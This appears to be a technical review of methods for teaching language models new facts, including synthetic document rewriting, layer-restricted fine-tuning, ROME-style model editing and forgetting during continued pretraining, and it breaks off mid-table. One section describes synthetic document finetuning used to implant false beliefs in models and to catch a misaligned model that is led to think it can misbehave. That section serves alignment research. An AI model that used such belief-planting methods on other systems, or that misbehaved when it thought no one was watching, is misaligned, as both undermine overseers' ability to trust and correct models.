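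The EntiGraph model gained 16.7 points on multiple-choice questions without access to the sources, about 80% of the 20.9 points that retrieval gave the original model. Combining the training with retrieval added only 2.3 points over retrieval alone, so someone who can keep the documents at hand and only wants answers to questions gains little from writing and training on 455 million tokens. After instruction tuning, the EntiGraph model could also summarise an article from its title and author alone. When asked for more detail, it added more of the article's main points and only a few more false claims, whereas a model trained on the original texts added mostly false claims.

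### Where the extra knowledge comes from

It may seem odd that rewriting can help at all, since EntiGraph adds no outside information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which the documents directly state a share p of all possible relations between entities. Training is pure memorisation: the language model knows a relation if and only if the training text states it. In each round of writing, EntiGraph picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of stated relations that leads from one to the other. If it finds one, it writes down the relation between the first entity and every other entity on the chain. The share of relations that the model knows after t rounds is then approximately

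share known ≈ p + C (1 − Σₖ μ(k) (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here C reflects how many pairs a chain can connect. Some pairs are easier to reach than others, so a share μ(k) of them has a probability aₖ of being filled in each round. If aₖ is 1%, about 37% of those pairs are still missing after 100 rounds, but less than 1% after 500. The easy pairs are filled in first and the hard ones take much longer, so growth is steep, then roughly logarithmic, then flat. The formula closely fits the measured accuracies up to 455 million tokens.

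The total cannot exceed p + C, because rewriting the documents can't add relations that don't follow from them. The language model that writes the texts does the reasoning. It has the document in its prompt, where combining facts and reversing them is easy. The trained model only has to memorise the results, so EntiGraph works around the weakness of continued pretraining without removing it.

So the trained model may also have been picking up GPT-4's own knowledge or skill. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment using the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write the text. Accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate with the amount of text, so most of the benefit seems to come from the documents. They also checked 150 sentences of GPT-4's text by hand. About half were matters of opinion, and nearly all the rest were accurate. They warn that a model writing about something harder, like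 a research paper, might make more things up.

### Later ways of rewriting documents

EntiGraph applies the same procedure to every document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead have the model propose ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a fact to something already known or making up quiz questions. The model then carries out each strategy separately, and the results become the training text. One version of the prompt describes the kind of test to come, such as a trivia competition, and the other doesn't mention a test.

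They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model for 20,000 steps in each condition, with about 4 billion words of generated text for each rewriting method. They tested it on questions about obscure Wikipedia trivia (SimpleWikiQA) and companies' financial filings (FinanceBench). Part of FinanceBench only requires finding information, while the full set also includes questions that require reasoning.

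| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, no test mentioned | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
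| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

Unlike in the news experiment, the model trained on repeated copies of the original documents for as many steps as it did with the other methods. Repetition taught the model something, but much less than rewriting did. Lin and colleagues found that generating more paraphrases or synthetic questions eventually stopped helping, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. They did not include EntiGraph, because Yang and colleagues had found it weaker than synthetic questions and answers on this kind of test.

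On the trivia questions, a model trained with Active Reading matched the untrained model given the document in its prompt. That is a modest standard, since a 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model given the same documents scored 90.6%. On the full FinanceBench set, the trained model still did far worse than a model given the document. Many of those questions require reasoning from several figures, which are apparently much more useful in the prompt than in the weights.

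The method also became less effective as the collection grew. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, recall of the original ones dropped substantially, although the larger set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. Using a learning rate 30 times higher and a larger share of ordinary pretraining text restored recall. With those changes, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens generated from the whole of Wikipedia, and it answered factual questions more accurately than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

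*Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) turns the facts in a small collection of documents into instructions with responses, then trains an instruction-tuned model on those instead of on the documents. Ovadia and colleagues report better recall and less forgetting than with continued pretraining, which makes sense if plain text gradually undoes a chat model's training. In the news experiment, though, synthetic instructions caused the most forgetting. Abonizio and colleagues suspect this was because the articles were so long that the instruction generator's prompt had room for only one example. If so, the quality of the generated text may matter more than its format.

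How much a model retains also depends on the training task. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, by Jan, Ali and colleagues, trained models on the same facts through different exercises. The models retained 48% of the facts after answering questions or filling in blanks, but only 17% after translating the text and 20% after converting it to a structured data format. This is probably because a translation exercise puts the fact in the prompt, so the model can copy it, the prediction error is small and the weights hardly change. Even after the better exercises, performance dropped sharply when the models had to apply the facts in a broader context.

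*Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares two ways of creating training questions about recent sports events for GPT-4. Generating more text about a document as a whole raised accuracy but could cover some facts heavily and others barely. Listing the facts first and generating examples for each one covered them more evenly.

### Synthetic documents in alignment research

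Alignment researchers use the same technique to change what a model believes. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere started with a description of a world in which some claim is true, even if it is false in reality. They had a language model write a large and varied set of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, then trained the target model on them by next-token prediction. The method worked for all but the most implausible claims. The researchers suggest using it to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, or to expose a misaligned model by making it falsely believe it has an opportunity to misbehave and seeing whether it takes it.

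A model that repeats an implanted claim may have learned no more than the models that could only recite a biography. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether the model uses the claim in related problems, such as rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it keeps to the claim when challenged or told to examine its own answer. The paper also uses simple classifiers to check whether the model's internal vectors represent the claim as they do true statements. Models trained on synthetic documents often passed these tests, while models given the claim through prompting or direct edits to their weights did not. Training was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. Models tended to abandon those claims when challenged, and the classifiers could often tell them apart from real knowledge.

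This result is better than the early experiments with invented facts would suggest, and the variety of the documents probably explains much of the difference. When a claim appears in news, textbooks and casual discussion, from many angles and in both orders, the model has been trained on most of the ways the claim can be worded.

Changing a model's behaviour with documents is harder than changing its answers, because the text doesn't specify what to do in a particular situation. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Both kinds of text reduced misbehaviour on a test built from fictional dilemmas, although neither gave the model practice at the test. Training the model to advise people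 on their own ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the same test. This is also transfer, since in the test the model faced the dilemma itself, but it is training on responses rather than continued pretraining on documents. When the researchers instead trained directly on situations like those in the test, the test score improved but the model did no better in separate audits of its behaviour.

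## What changes when only the middle-upper layers are updated?

An alternative to rewriting documents is to leave the text unchanged and update only some of the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues compared updating all parameters with updating only the middle-upper layers, using the same texts.

Their first test used 500 new facts from RippleEdit, each written as one sentence. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on one sentence at a time. The middle-upper layers of this model are layers 10 to 12 of 16. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

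| | Verbatim efficacy | Non-verbatim efficacy | Non-verbatim specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the sentence | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Full update | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| Middle-upper-layer update | 41.8% | 9.7% | 26.3% |

The full update taught the model to give the answer in the new sentence, but it lowered specificity by 11.7 points, about two-fifths of its starting level. Updating only the middle-upper layers produced a little under half the gain in verbatim efficacy and lowered specificity by only 1.4 points. Neither update taught the model to use the new fact. Non-verbatim efficacy stayed within 1.5 points of the original 9.2% after both updates, although the model scored 22.4% when the sentence was in its prompt.

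The size of the specificity loss depends partly on how answers are scored. When Liu and colleagues instead checked whether the output contained a listed answer word for word, specificity was 23.2% before the update, 17.3% after the full update, and 24.1% after the middle-upper-layer update. The full update still did worse, but its loss was only half as large as under the other scoring method.

### The six types of question

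RippleEdit represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Prince, sibling and Nicholas Carminowe. The first four question types in the table measure efficacy, and the last two measure specificity. The third column gives the share of questions whose answer appears in the new sentence.

| Type | Example | Answer in the sentence | Before | Full update | Middle-upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
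| Logical generalisation: a fact that follows from the relation itself | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | 55% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 15.8% |
| Compositionality I: a further fact about the new object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | 12% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 12.0% |
| Compositionality II: the same fact, reached through something else | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 100% | 9.3% | 89.3% | 32.2% |
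| Subject aliasing: the same fact, with another name for the subject | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | 100% | 8.2% | 93.0% | 51.7% |
| Relation specificity: a different fact about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 3% | 29.0% | 17.8% | 28.0% |
| Forgetfulness: earlier answers that are still true | Who are Prince's siblings? (Tyka Nelson is still one) | 82% | 10.4% | 3.3% | 10.9% |

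Almost all the gain in verbatim efficacy comes from Compositionality II and subject aliasing, where the right answer is always the object of the new sentence. These two types make up 1,050 of the 1,373 verbatim efficacy questions. On the other 323, the published scores imply averages of about 22% before training, 24% after the full update and 26% after the middle-upper-layer update. Some of these questions reverse the sentence, for example by giving Nicholas Carminowe when the right answer is Prince. Training on a sentence in one order rarely teaches a model the reverse.

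After the full update, the model did nearly as well when a question identified Prince by his record label as when it used his full name. After the middle-upper-layer update, it did much worse with the record label. The full update's result with the record label could be propagation, but the losses on both types of specificity question suggest that the model had started to repeat the new name too readily.

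### A test with famous people and places

Controlled RippleEdit, the dataset that includes Adam Jacobson, replaces RippleEdit's obscure subjects with 189 well-known people, countries, events and other entities, and covers 38 kinds of fact about them. Each text links an invented person or company to three of these entities, and every efficacy question requires propagation. For the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, the middle-upper layers were 18 to 22.

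Liu and colleagues' own method, PropMEND, needs training in advance, so they also held some of the well-known entities and relations out of that training to use for testing. The last two columns cover questions where both the entity and the relation were held out.

| Model and update | Efficacy | Specificity | Efficacy, held-back questions | Specificity, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
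| Qwen, before | 8.0% | 91.2% | 9.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen, full update | 12.0% | 88.2% | 11.2% | 82.0% |
| Qwen, middle-upper | 8.4% | 91.2% | 10.4% | 90.4% |
| Llama 1B, before | 8.3% | 94.7% | 10.9% | 90.7% |
| Llama 1B, full update | 18.1% | 80.2% | 12.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama 1B, middle-upper | 8.5% | 93.7% | 11.5% | 90.1% |

The full update lowered Qwen's specificity by three points on the main questions and nine on the held-back ones. Continued pretraining has no advance training stage, so for this method the held-back questions are just a different set, with questions such as when the French Revolution took place or who created *Spirited Away*. Qwen's answers to them may be easier to disturb, since putting the text in its prompt, which changes no parameters, also lowered specificity more on the held-back questions (from 91.1% to 81.5%) than on the main ones (from 91.2% to 86.2%).

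Model size may matter too. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the full update raised efficacy on the main questions from 8.1% to 18.4%, about the same gain as in the 1-billion-parameter model, but specificity fell by only 5.6 points, compared with 14.5 in the smaller model.

Updating only the middle-upper layers left specificity almost unchanged in both models. But efficacy on the main questions rose by only 0.4 points in Qwen and 0.2 in Llama, so by this measure the models learned almost nothing.

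### Better layers or a smaller change?

The restricted update learned less than the full update in every test where the full update learned anything. Its better specificity could therefore come from making a smaller change, since a model that barely changes will forget little, whichever layers change. This means the result doesn't establish that the middle-upper layers are a safer place to store new facts.

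This is a serious possibility because Liu and colleagues used the same training settings to update three layers as they did to update all 16. They did not compensate for training fewer layers by raising the learning rate or taking more than four steps.

Both updates also used a version of Adam, which rescales gradients so that most parameters move by roughly the learning rate early in training, whatever the size of their gradients. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) saw this with a similar optimiser in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. The largest gradients were near the two ends of their model, but training changed all the layers almost equally. If the same is true here, updating only three of the 16 layers removes most of the total change.

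Updating only the middle-upper layers may do less damage partly because it changes the model less. For a small change to the parameters, the gain on the new text grows in proportion to the size of the change. Damage to something the model already does well grows with roughly the square of the change, because training has left the parameters near a point where small moves make little difference. By this rule, an update with 47% of the full update's gain would do about 22% of its damage (0.47² ≈ 0.22). On RippleEdit, that would be a specificity loss of 2.6 points, while the middle-upper-layer update lost 1.4. Scores on questions won't follow this rule exactly, so the remaining difference is weak evidence that the choice of layers matters.

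A comparison at equal efficacy would be a better test. Researchers could train the middle-upper layers harder until verbatim efficacy reached 76%, or stop the full update at 41.8%, and then compare specificity. They could also run both updates at several learning rates and plot specificity against efficacy for each. Liu and colleagues' results on RippleEdit give one point on each curve. If the curves matched, a gentler full update would work as well as the restricted one. If the middle-upper curve were higher, the restriction would be helping. Repeating the test with three layers at the bottom or top would then show whether the position of the layers mattered.

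De Cao and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained models to change their answer to one question, stopping when the answer changed or after 100 steps. They compared training all the layers with training only the layer that worked best on validation data, which was the first layer in both tasks.

| Task | Layers trained | Gave the new answer | Kept its other answers | Gave the new answer to paraphrases |
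|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | First | 98.7% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Question answering | All | 100% | 67.6% | 97.8% |
| Fact-checking | First | 100% | 99.4% | 42.2% |
| Fact-checking | All | 100% | 87.0% | 95.6% |

Training one layer preserved far more of the model's other answers, with nearly equal success on the original question. In fact-checking, though, the change often failed to carry over to paraphrases, so the one-layer update had still learned less. In question answering, the one-layer update was 8 points worse on paraphrases but 24 points better at keeping other answers, which suggests that restricting the layers can do more than weaken the update. However, the models learned from question-answer pairs instead of documents, and the best layer was at the bottom of the model.

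How far the weights move can also have a large effect, even when the number of trained layers stays the same. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) trained one layer of GPT-2 XL to complete a statement with a false answer, with and without a cap on how far each weight could move. Both versions made the false answer more likely than the true one in at least 99% of cases. The researchers measured specificity by how often the true answer was still the more likely one for similar subjects. The rate was 78.1% before training, 40.4% after training without the cap and 70.3% after training with it. However, the cap also reduced success on paraphrases from 87.9% to 48.7%.

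A comparison at equal efficacy therefore has to include reworded questions. Otherwise, an update that taught the model only one wording could look more precise than one that taught it the fact.

### Why choose these layers?

Liu and colleagues chose this band while tuning PropMEND. PropMEND builds on MEND, which changes the top three layers by default, but they found that it propagated facts better when it changed lower ones. They then used the same band for continued pretraining, though the best band for a plain gradient update may be different.

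The broader idea of targeting particular layers owes much to causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced to find where a model recalls a fact. They start with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", and run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they record the vector at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
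3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded vector, at one layer and one token.

The tracing effect is the probability that returns:

effect = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the vector at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average. At the same token, restoring only the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only their attention outputs recovered just 1.6.

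Meng and colleagues then tested whether they could write new facts in the same place. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix, W, of a single feed-forward layer. They take the vector k that represents the subject there and search for an output v that would make the model give the new answer. They then change the matrix so that it turns k into v, with as little disturbance as possible to its other stored pairs:

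new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C summarises the inputs that normally reach the matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, and Λ is a vector chosen so that (new W)k = v. Like a gradient step on one token, the update adds an outer product to W, but C⁻¹ turns it away from directions that many other inputs share. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0% on efficacy and 96.4% on paraphrases. Specificity was 75.4%, close to the 78.1% before editing.

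ROME's edits generalised best at layer 18 of 48, a little above the layer with the largest causal tracing effect. Both layers are roughly a third of the way up, which corresponds to layer 5 or 6 in the small Llama model. Causal tracing therefore points to layers well below 10 to 12. Liu and colleagues themselves used layers 1 to 5 of the small Llama model for MEMIT, a later version of ROME.

### Does a fact's location show where to edit?

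*Does Localization Inform Editing?* challenges the assumption that causal tracing shows which layer to edit. The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and used ROME to edit each fact at several layers. If a fact has to be changed where it is stored, ROME should work best where that fact's tracing effect is largest. But at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero.

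The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many layers work, though. ROME's average score for producing the new answer was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from failures at that last layer. Edits may work at so many layers because each layer adds to the same running list of numbers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute.

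The same study also tested a method closer to continued pretraining, ordinary gradient training of one layer or five neighbouring layers with a cap on weight changes. The choice of layer explained about three-quarters of the variation in how well the model learned the new answer. It explained only 0.5% of the variation in specificity for one layer and 1.4% for five, so moving the update up or down made little difference to what it disturbed. This favours the explanation that Liu and colleagues' results came from changing the model less, although the cap may have kept damage low at every layer and hidden real differences between layers.

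On one of its other measures, the study found that edits to later layers generally did less harm. Before each edit, the researchers had the model write short descriptions of the subject, for example by continuing "Paris is a", and then checked how well the edited model still predicted them. This measure resembles RippleEdit's relation specificity, which tests other facts about the same subject, so the result gives some independent support for training above the middle.

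### Layers with large gradients

Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024), in *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*, chose layers by their gradients instead of by tracing stored facts. They divided the gradient for words that expressed a new or changed fact by the gradient for ordinary text. In GPT-2, this ratio was highest in the early and middle layers. They then continued pretraining on a year of Wikipedia edits, training only the parts of the model where the ratio was above average.

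They measured perplexity on missing phrases in three sets of text. One concerned familiar entities and tested for forgetting. The others concerned new entities and facts that had changed. Lower is better, and these are the results for 2020:

| Model and training | Familiar entities | New entities | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 110 million parameters, before | 55.26 | 62.59 | 80.51 |
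| All layers | 64.13 | 72.42 | 83.39 |
| High-gradient layers only | 57.75 | 65.08 | 74.55 |
| All layers, with a penalty on parameter changes | 57.55 | 64.60 | 76.67 |
| GPT-2, 770 million parameters, before | 30.90 | 41.39 | 62.99 |
| All layers | 34.79 | 43.97 | 56.72 |
| High-gradient layers only | 34.13 | 44.20 | 55.19 |
| All layers, with a penalty on parameter changes | 34.78 | 43.92 | 57.34 |

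In the smaller model, training fewer layers improved all three scores compared with training every layer, so it did not preserve old knowledge by learning less. But training every layer had made this model worse even on new entities, which suggests that the updates were too large. Training every layer with a penalty on parameter changes gave almost the same improvement, so limiting those changes could explain most of the benefit.

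The penalty had little effect in the larger model. Selecting layers still helped that model slightly with familiar entities and changed facts, but not with new entities. The study measured only perplexity, not how well the models answered questions.

### Should the middle layers learn or stay fixed?

Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about the middle of the model. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, recommend training it. They studied fine-tuning on examples of a task instead of new documents, using LoRA on different fifths of the layers and keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly equal. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems after training on the second fifth from the bottom, compared with 28% after training on every layer. (The paper calls this fifth "upper-middle",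 but its own numbering puts it below the middle.)

To check what a 13-billion-parameter model had retained, Zhao and colleagues measured its perplexity on the text of an instruction-following benchmark. Perplexity was 14.53 before training, 14.54 after training the third and fourth fifths of the layers, 14.61 after the bottom fifth, 14.65 after the top fifth and 14.70 after all the layers. Training the middle layers raised perplexity least, but even training all the layers raised it by only about 1%.

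Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, found that changes to the middle layers harmed reading comprehension the most. They continued pretraining the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages, then restored six layers at a time to their original weights while keeping the new weights in the other layers. Translation scores use ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

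| Layers restored | Change in reading comprehension | Change in translation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | +2.2 points | +0.26 |
| 5 to 10 | +4.1 points | +0.75 |
| 10 to 15 | +5.9 points | −3.47 |
| 24 to 29 | −0.3 points | −4.28 |
| 27 to 32 | +0.4 points | −18.50 |

Restoring layers 10 to 15 recovered the most comprehension but undid some of the improvement in translation. Keeping those layers fixed throughout training also helped comprehension. Ahuja and Blevins trained a separate model for each of five language families. Average comprehension was 69.9% before training, 69.6% after training every layer, and 71.1% after training with layers 10 to 15 fixed. Fixing those layers made the models only slightly worse at predicting text in the new languages. Average perplexity fell from 10.19 to 7.56, compared with 7.30 when every layer was trained.

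This need not contradict Liu and colleagues' method of training only layers around the middle, because they trained layers higher up. Their bands run from about 63% to 82% of the way up their models, while Gemma's layers 10 to 15 run from 29% to 47%. The closest match in the table is layers 24 to 29, where undoing the training did not improve comprehension. This suggests that training those layers had done little harm to comprehension, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' results.

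The conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results is harder to explain. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored best on mathematics when they trained the second fifth of its layers, which overlaps the layers that Ahuja and Blevins found best to leave alone. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, on a benchmark of toxic language, training the fifth tenth of the layers gave the best accuracy, 47.7%. The seventh and eighth tenths, which cover nearly the same depth as Liu and colleagues' bands, gave 45.0% and 42.2%.

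The two studies used very different training material, and the best layers to update may depend on what a model is learning. They also depend on which ability researchers want to protect. In Gemma, restoring layers 27 to 32 made almost no difference to reading comprehension but lowered translation performance by 18.5 points.

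## How much unrelated ability is lost?

Two studies from September 2026 found nearly opposite results. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues) reports that full updates severely damaged the general abilities of an 8-billion-parameter model taught one document at a time. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues) reports that six models' average scores on thirteen benchmarks hardly changed after training on billions of tokens of recent web pages.

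### Teaching a model one document

Rakotonirina and colleagues at Amazon adapted Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, separately to each document in five collections, then asked it questions about that document. The collections' average document lengths ranged from about 1,000 tokens for earnings reports to 11,700 for patient records.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on questions and answers about the documents instead of the documents themselves. A larger model wrote questions about each document, and Qwen3-8B answered them with the document in its prompt. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to give the same answers without the document, by matching the probabilities it had given to every possible next token when the document was in the prompt. This is self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate an earlier copy of itself or one given more information. They generated 40,000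 examples per collection, or about 2,000 for the average patient record and 80 for the average technical support note. The full update in this study therefore uses different text and a different loss from continued pretraining.

The scores below are out of 100. They measure word overlap with the correct answer for research papers and the percentage of correct answers for the other collections.

| Documents | No document | Document in the prompt | LoRA | Full update |
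|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 75.3 | 69.0 |
| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 73.7 | 72.8 |
| Research papers | 19.2 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 39.8 |
| Company earnings reports | 2.9 | 66.8 | 49.0 | 41.6 |
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Average | 24.9 | 73.6 | 64.5 | 59.8 |

The full update did worse than LoRA on average, although it could change far more of the model. It fell furthest behind on research papers, where extra words lower the score, and on earnings reports, where the answer has to be a valid formula. It matched the prompt on the support notes, where another model judged whether free-form answers were right. Rakotonirina and colleagues connect this pattern to forgetting. The model may have learned the documents but lost some of its ability to answer in the required form.

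These scores were measured with the right adapted model already chosen for each question. When the model was instead built by searching for relevant documents and averaging the LoRA additions trained on them, accuracy on the support notes fell from 57.4% with one document to 23.5% with three. Training one set of additions on all the documents together gave 40.0%.

The paper measures general abilities by testing three adapted models from each collection on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (writing short programs), IFEval (following exact instructions) and MMLU. LoRA kept all four scores close to the original model's at every rank tested. The full update "severely degrades" general abilities, but the paper gives no exact scores for it.

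The closest figures come from MLP adapters, small extra networks inserted into every layer. Narrow adapters did no harm, but the widest lowered the mathematics score from about 92% to about 60%, and the other three scores fell too. Because MLP adapters with a similar number of parameters did more damage than LoRA, Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that LoRA's low rank protects the model. But the learning rate also mattered a great deal. The widest adapters used 0.00002, the same as the full update, while at 0.0001 the mathematics score of a large adapter fell to 24%.

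A model can lose benchmark points when none of its weights change. The study also tested cartridges, which are trained internal vectors that the model reads before each question in place of the document. They scored 70.6 on questions about the documents, better than LoRA or the full update, but lowered scores on the control benchmarks by 6% on average, mostly in coding. The losses were much larger in Gemma-3-12B, where mathematics fell from 88.7% to 36.1% and instruction following from 78.4% to 39.2%. Removing the cartridge restores the original model, so the abilities were still there but the model couldn't use them properly. A full update may do some of its damage in the same way, and a benchmark score can't show whether an ability is gone or just harder to use.

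### Training on billions of tokens of newer text

Öncel and colleagues used ordinary continued pretraining on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, and included only pages collected after each model's original training data ended. One set had 6 billion tokens from the highest-rated pages, and a broader set had 40 billion.

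The models were tested on Daily Oracle, a set of true/false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. Questions about events before a model's cutoff measure how much of its older knowledge it retains. The main score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every possible answer equal weight, so a model gains little by always choosing "true". The table also lists how many tokens per parameter each model was originally trained on.

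| Model | Original tokens per parameter | Change on newer events | Change on older events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Öncel and colleagues report that five of the six models improved on older events, although the change for Llama-3.1-8B rounds to zero. Every model's average accuracy on thirteen general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. These benchmarks included tests of common sense, science, basic arithmetic and general knowledge.

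The researchers think scores on older events were better because much of the "new" text wasn't new. Only 30–40% of the page addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl of the web. The rest were pages that had been crawled before, and some had probably not changed. Training on them acts as replay, which means mixing text like the original training data into the new data. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training a model on only the new addresses.

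Another of their tests suggests that learned facts aren't the whole explanation. They wrote questions from pages published after the last of the training text, about events the models could not have read about. Five of the six models improved on these too. The average gain across all six was 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the newer events that the training text did cover. The models may have become more familiar with the people and situations in recent news, or better at answering this kind of question. Either change could also raise scores on older events and hide some lost facts. On multiple-choice questions about older events, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B got slightly worse, and only their true/false results improved.

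### Why the results differ

The choice of model doesn't seem to be the reason. In a supplementary test, Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen3-8B, the same model family and size that the Amazon study used, although possibly a version without instruction tuning. Its average on the thirteen benchmarks went from 0.720 to 0.725. The training and the tests differed in many other ways:

| | One document at a time | Recent web pages |
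|---|---|---|
| Training text | Generated questions and answers about one document | 6 or 40 billion tokens on many subjects |
| Passes through the text | Up to 20 | Usually one |
| Learning rate for the full update | 0.00002 | 0.000001 to 0.00003 in the best runs |
| Text like the original training data | None added | A large share |
| Main starting models | Instruction-tuned | Base models |
| Tests of general abilities | Mathematics, coding, instruction following, general knowledge | Thirteen tests, mostly multiple-choice |

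The breadth of the training data is probably the most important difference. When every example is about the same patient, a change that makes the model worse at programming doesn't increase the training loss, so training doesn't correct it. A broad set of web pages includes science, history and arithmetic, so training on it keeps exercising many of the abilities that the benchmarks test.

Repetition alone did little harm. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B for about seven passes over the 6-billion-token set, and its average on the thirteen benchmarks was 0.47, the same as after one pass. Repeating a single document is different because the model sees the same narrow subject every time. But training on a narrow collection doesn't always cause visible damage. In the experiment with 117 news articles, brief training on the unmodified articles raised the average on the control benchmarks.

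The learning rate explains part of the difference. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, instruction-tuned four models with about a billion parameters at several learning rates. Among models that reached the same training loss, those trained at lower rates kept more of their other abilities. Higher rates changed the models' internal representations more for the same improvement on the training data.

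The best learning rate varies widely between models. Öncel and colleagues tried nine rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003 on Gemma-3-1B. Its overall news score started at 0.46, peaked at 0.51 with a rate of 0.00003 and fell to 0.45 at the highest rate. They recommend about 0.00003 for learning recent facts, but a slightly lower rate reduced OLMo2-1B's score from 0.45 before training to 0.44. That model scored 0.50 with a rate of 0.000001.

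The failed OLMo2-1B run used a learning rate of 0.000026, slightly higher than the 0.00002 the Amazon team used for full updates. It trained on broad text, and its average score across thirteen tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, though it lost more on some tasks, including six points on arithmetic. A high learning rate is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the severe losses in the Amazon study.

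LoRA did well in both studies, and with ranks of 128 or more it learned about as much from the web text as a full update. On newer events, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.484 to 0.525 with rank 128 and 0.534 with rank 256, compared with 0.540 for the full update. LoRA needed less memory but took about as long to train. It did not always protect general abilities better, though. The LoRA version of Gemma-3-1B with the best news score lost four points on arithmetic, compared with two for the best single-pass full update.

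Whether the update comes before or after instruction tuning could also matter. Öncel and colleagues trained base models on the new text and then instruction-tuned two of them. One of these, OLMo2-7B, averaged 53% on the news questions, compared with 48% for a version that was instruction-tuned without the update. Instruction tuning after the update may repair any damage to the way a model answers. Rakotonirina and colleagues updated a model that was already instruction-tuned and tested it without further instruction tuning.

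The web-text study also used less demanding tests. Its thirteen benchmarks include no coding, instruction following, or mathematics problems that require written reasoning over several steps. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to prefer the right option. The study's finding that almost nothing was lost therefore does not cover several of the abilities that the Amazon study found most at risk.

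Large-scale specialised training gives results between these extremes. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested Qwen models that had continued pretraining on large collections of code or mathematics. They found low to moderate losses across subjects. The mathematics models lost more than the coding models, and bigger models lost less. Some of the apparent forgetting was a formatting problem. When asked who the US president was, a coding model might respond and then continue with program code, which sometimes contained the answer. Giving the model a few examples of the required format reduced the problem.

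### How averages hide losses

A stable average can contain large changes on individual tasks. OLMo2-7B averaged 0.73 both before and after training on the web text:

| Task | Before | After |
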